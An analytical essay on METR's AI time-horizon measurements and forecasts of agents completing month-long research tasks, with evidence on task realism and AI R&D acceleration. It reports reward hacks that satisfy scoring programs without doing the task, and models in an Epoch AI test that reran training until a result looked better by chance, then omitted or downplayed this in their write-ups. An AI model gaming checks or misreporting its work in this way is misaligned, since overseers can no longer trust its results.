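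Automatic tests can also pass work that they should fail. METR looks for reward hacks, which are attempts that satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and has several people review the runs it flags. A company that reruns an agent until the tests pass gives the agent more chances to find such a shortcut, and if the agent can never do the task, any pass will be false.

Some mistakes do harm before anyone finds them. A faulty change to a live payment system can lose money within minutes, and a badly chosen measure can misdirect months of later research. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success to focus on. Running more attempts wouldn't help if the same poor measure were used to pick the best one. METR concluded that the model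 probably couldn't "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though that standard is stricter than succeeding half the time.

### Which work can tolerate a 50% success rate

A 50% success rate best suits work where checking the result takes little effort and a faulty result is unlikely to pass. Examples are making a program faster without changing its output, moving software to a new language while the old version still runs for comparison, and finding a security hole that a working attack can demonstrate. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, imperfectly, jobs that would each have taken a person weeks or months. In March 2026, Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified tasks like these.

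Some AI research is also easy to check. In a NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a set score as quickly as possible, so an attempt can be judged by measuring the score and the training time. METR (2026) relied partly on a version of this task when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from an earlier model on verifiable tasks.

Much other work needs a higher success rate. A company can't retry the migration of its only copy of a database, and a security review that finds no flaws may have missed them. Finding out whether a research direction was a good choice can take as long as the research itself. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There is little reason to expect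 that more attempts would have produced a good design, and the staff would have had to review each one.

A company can limit the damage from failures in some of this work by checking it in stages. On the logistic curve above, an AI with a one-month horizon would pass about 93% of one-day tasks. If a month-long project divided neatly into twenty such tasks, the AI would have to redo only one or two days' work. But someone would have to check the work twenty times, and research in which each result changes the plan won't divide that neatly.

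Some work needs 80% success, the standard the AI Futures Project used for its coding milestones. If current trends continue, an AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% fairly soon after reaching it at 50%. If the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon, closing the gap takes 2.3 doublings. At the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that is about eight months, which moves the fast projection from September 2027 to May 2028. At the older pace of 207 days per doubling, it is 16 months, which moves the slow projection from May 2028 to September 2029. If the gap is a factor of ten, the waits are 12 and 23 months.

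A 99% standard would add a much longer delay. If the curve keeps its shape as models improve and progress continues at the current pace, models would meet that standard 22 months after the 50% milestone with a constant hazard rate, 28 months with the logistic curve and about three years with the Weibull.

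## Whether the test tasks stand for real software and research work

These dates all apply to METR's test tasks, which leave out much of what makes real work hard. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that a program scores every task, that no task involves working with or against other agents, and that few tasks penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a scarce resource. The task environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

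### Context

Someone who has maintained a code base for years can change it much faster than a newcomer, and METR's task lengths are based on newcomers' times. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio holds on its test tasks, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 equals 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's time. A horizon of one month of a maintainer's time would then arrive 2.3 to 4.2 doublings after METR's one-month milestone, or 8 to 15 months later at the current pace.

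Witkin makes the harshest use of this comparison in *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer. Witkin mainly argues that METR overstates AI's abilities by measuring contrived tasks against inflated human times. METR found its 140 baseliners mostly through its staff's professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that each task had about three successful timings. METR paid by the hour, so slow work earned more, and only the fastest person on a task got a bonus for speed. In recordings of 50 attempts, METR found that people doing 5-to-15-minute tasks spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

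Some of these criticisms matter less for the one-month horizon. Reading time is a small part of a task that lasts days, and with so few people on each task, each had a realistic chance of winning the speed bonus. Newcomers' times are also the right comparison for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer. But for a company deciding whether AI can replace its experienced engineers, Witkin is right that METR's human completion times are too long.

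METR's defenders reply that inflated times would raise every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin answers that the inflation may be uneven, because expertise can't save much time on a very short task but might save a lot on a long one. Suppose insiders and outsiders take equally long on one-minute tasks, and the gap grows smoothly until outsiders need a month for tasks that insiders finish in a tenth of the time. Going from the shortest of these tasks to the longest then takes 13.3 doublings of outsider time but only 10 of insider time. If the horizon doubled every 110 days on METR's scale, it would double every 147 days on the insiders' scale.

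Nobody has shown whether the bias overstates or understates growth in time horizons. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, as ErnestScribbler suggests it may have, true growth is faster than measured. Lifland and Jurkovic's view that familiarity matters less on longer projects also points towards faster growth. Horizons grow exponentially even in the example above, which favours Witkin.

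### Scoring

A program can check that code produces the right output, but it is harder to check automatically whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project or solves the customer's actual problem. Even if a change passes every test, a maintainer can reasonably reject it because it duplicates existing code or will be hard to modify later.

Epoch AI instead judged models' work by the standard it applies to its employees. The tasks were ones its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The scoring gave partial credit, so this does not mean that 65% of the work was ready to use. A report can meet two thirds of the requirements and still need its analysis redone.

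A model can also pass a task by recalling material from its training. Witkin confirmed 35 of the HCAST task families in METR's 2025 collection and found that 11 had public solutions and that the tasks in another ten were public, so models may have seen this material in training. METR has since revised the collection twice, so these counts do not carry over to the latest measurements, but they are a reason to be careful with the early part of the trend.

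Human grading is slow and graders disagree, so automatic scoring is a sensible choice for a measure that has to compare models over many years. But developers also use automatic scoring to train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check success, as Newsroom America noted in its report on METR's November results. If developers keep getting most of their gains this way, models could improve faster on verifiable tasks than on others, and the one-month horizon would be a weaker indicator of their ability to do real work by the time they reached it.

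### Messiness

METR tried to measure how far its tasks fall short of real ones. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features of messy work and counted how many each task of a minute or longer had. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but they improved on both at a similar rate.

Witkin thinks the results on messy tasks should have been METR's headline, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That fairly described models in early 2025. But if messiness only lowers success by a fixed amount on METR's curve, better models will overcome it. With the typical slope from 2025, messiness that cuts an agent's success rate from 50% to 30% has the same effect as making the task 2.7 times as long. At the current pace of progress, that is a delay of about five months. A cut from 50% to 10% would mean a delay of about 13 months.

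I would trust these delays more if METR's messy tasks were messier. Even the messiest were scored automatically and involved no other agents. Running a software project for a client who changes the requirements every week is much messier than that, and similar rates of improvement across METR's more and less messy tasks are weak evidence about progress on such work.

### Research judgment

Research also requires deciding what is worth doing, so METR included judgment tasks in its November 2026 tests. Models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Human working time is a poor guide to how hard such tasks are for models. A person can often tell in a few minutes that an argument is bad, while a model that handles day-long programming tasks may miss it.

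A test of how well a model judges research proposals gives a rough estimate of its gap with human researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers rate proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong and consistent preferences. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it might be barely better than guessing, though it is very likely below the human score.

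*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether models can produce a research result from start to finish. It asks an agent to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the method too recently for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to have seen it. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access.

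Sol's method reached 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time it reached 15%. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and the transcripts show that they recognised the result would be misleading. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 barely mentioned them.

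The target was high because published methods are the ideas that worked, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also fail to match one. That doesn't explain the misleading write-ups or the results of newer models, which probably had the paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after some bad results. Both still fell short of the original, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

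*别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese reprint of a Nature Portfolio article, describes a test that found a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. A team including the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing budget unused. The researchers who wrote the papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

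The original authors may judge someone else's answer to their question harshly, and some researchers think tighter controls on the system would fix part of the problem. Still, the agent did the engineering, which is mostly what METR's tasks cover, and failed on decisions that those tasks mostly leave out.

### OpenAI's own tasks

Data from inside an AI company avoid the problem of contrived tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring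 training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures can be roughly compared with METR's. If a typical task in each band is near the middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), drawing METR's curve through the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. At that rate, the horizon doubles every five months and would reach one month on OpenAI's tasks in mid-2029. METR's 27 hours is twelve times as long as the October horizon.

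The writer Ramez Naam uses a much larger gap to argue against the popular forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons using OpenAI's data and similar data from Google. For the same models, Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

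Naam's essay reconstructs the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on many benchmarks, rather than taking them from METR's tests, and the results look too high. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of METR's 27 hours, or about five and a half hours, the ratio drops from 133 to about 27, which is still a big gap.

The 80% standard widens the gap further, because some real tasks are impossible or badly described. If no one can do 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate, an agent has to pass 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks have less effect on a 50% horizon. Naam lists them among the objections to the argument.

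OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate. If they give agents only work they expect to go well, the success rates overstate how well agents would do on research as a whole. If they delegate harder work as models improve, the rates understate progress, and Naam's slow growth may partly reflect more ambitious requests. A task also stops counting as unassisted when a researcher steps in, even if the agent needed only a quick answer to a question any new employee would have asked.

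Context could explain most of the remaining gap. OpenAI's bands use estimated human effort, and if the estimates reflect how long OpenAI's own researchers would take, 2.2 hours of their time could be 11 to 40 hours for METR's newcomers. METR's 27 hours falls inside that range, so its horizon is compatible with OpenAI's success rates. I don't think this shows that the two measures agree, because the factor of 5 to 18 comes from a few changes to one code base. Either way, METR's 27 hours represents far less work than an experienced researcher would do in 27 hours.

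### Faster research before the milestone

Some evidence also suggests that the measure understates what AI can do. In March 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra cited a web browser and a C compiler built by AI that would have taken people weeks or months. A company with plenty of such exactly specified work could have AI complete month-long projects well before METR measured a one-month horizon.

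AI can also speed up research without completing long projects. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with longer tasks. But the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, and several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents handled most of them, according to Fortune (2026). This help can be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the cost of the heaviest use of coding agents at $23,000 a day.

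More experiments don't necessarily mean faster progress. The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

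The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models strengthens the case for a sustained acceleration. But the index is built from benchmarks, so anyone who accepts Naam's complaint about benchmarks should doubt that a doubling on the index means a doubling of progress in real work.

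A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that computing power also drives progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ (labour × experiment computing power)^(1/2)

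If computing power keeps growing as before, the uplift to labour has to be the square of two to three, or four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. The four-to-nine range assumes that labour and computing power count equally, and it would fall to about three to five if labour counted for two thirds.

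The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts substantially in response to METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. With one, a company would do better using only AI researchers than using the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

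Their forecasts depend on the upper part of a wide range. Applying the same 80% share to METR's low figure of 1.3 gives an acceleration due to AI of only about 1.2. The group's simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The latest date comes from the extrapolation based on self-reported uplift, even though employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

Whatever the right figure is, Anthropic's acceleration came before anyone had measured a one-month horizon. This is possible because if AI does 90% of researchers' work in negligible time, they can get through ten times as much, even if no task it takes over is longer than a day. The researchers still have to do the other 10%, and the work stops without them.

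An agent that reached the milestone by completing half of all month-long verifiable tasks could still choose poor research directions or hide its failed experiments, and a company that relied on it would need people to catch both. Fortune reported that in September 2026, people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided when to deploy a system. A longer horizon on software tasks would not by itself mean that AI could take over any of those decisions.
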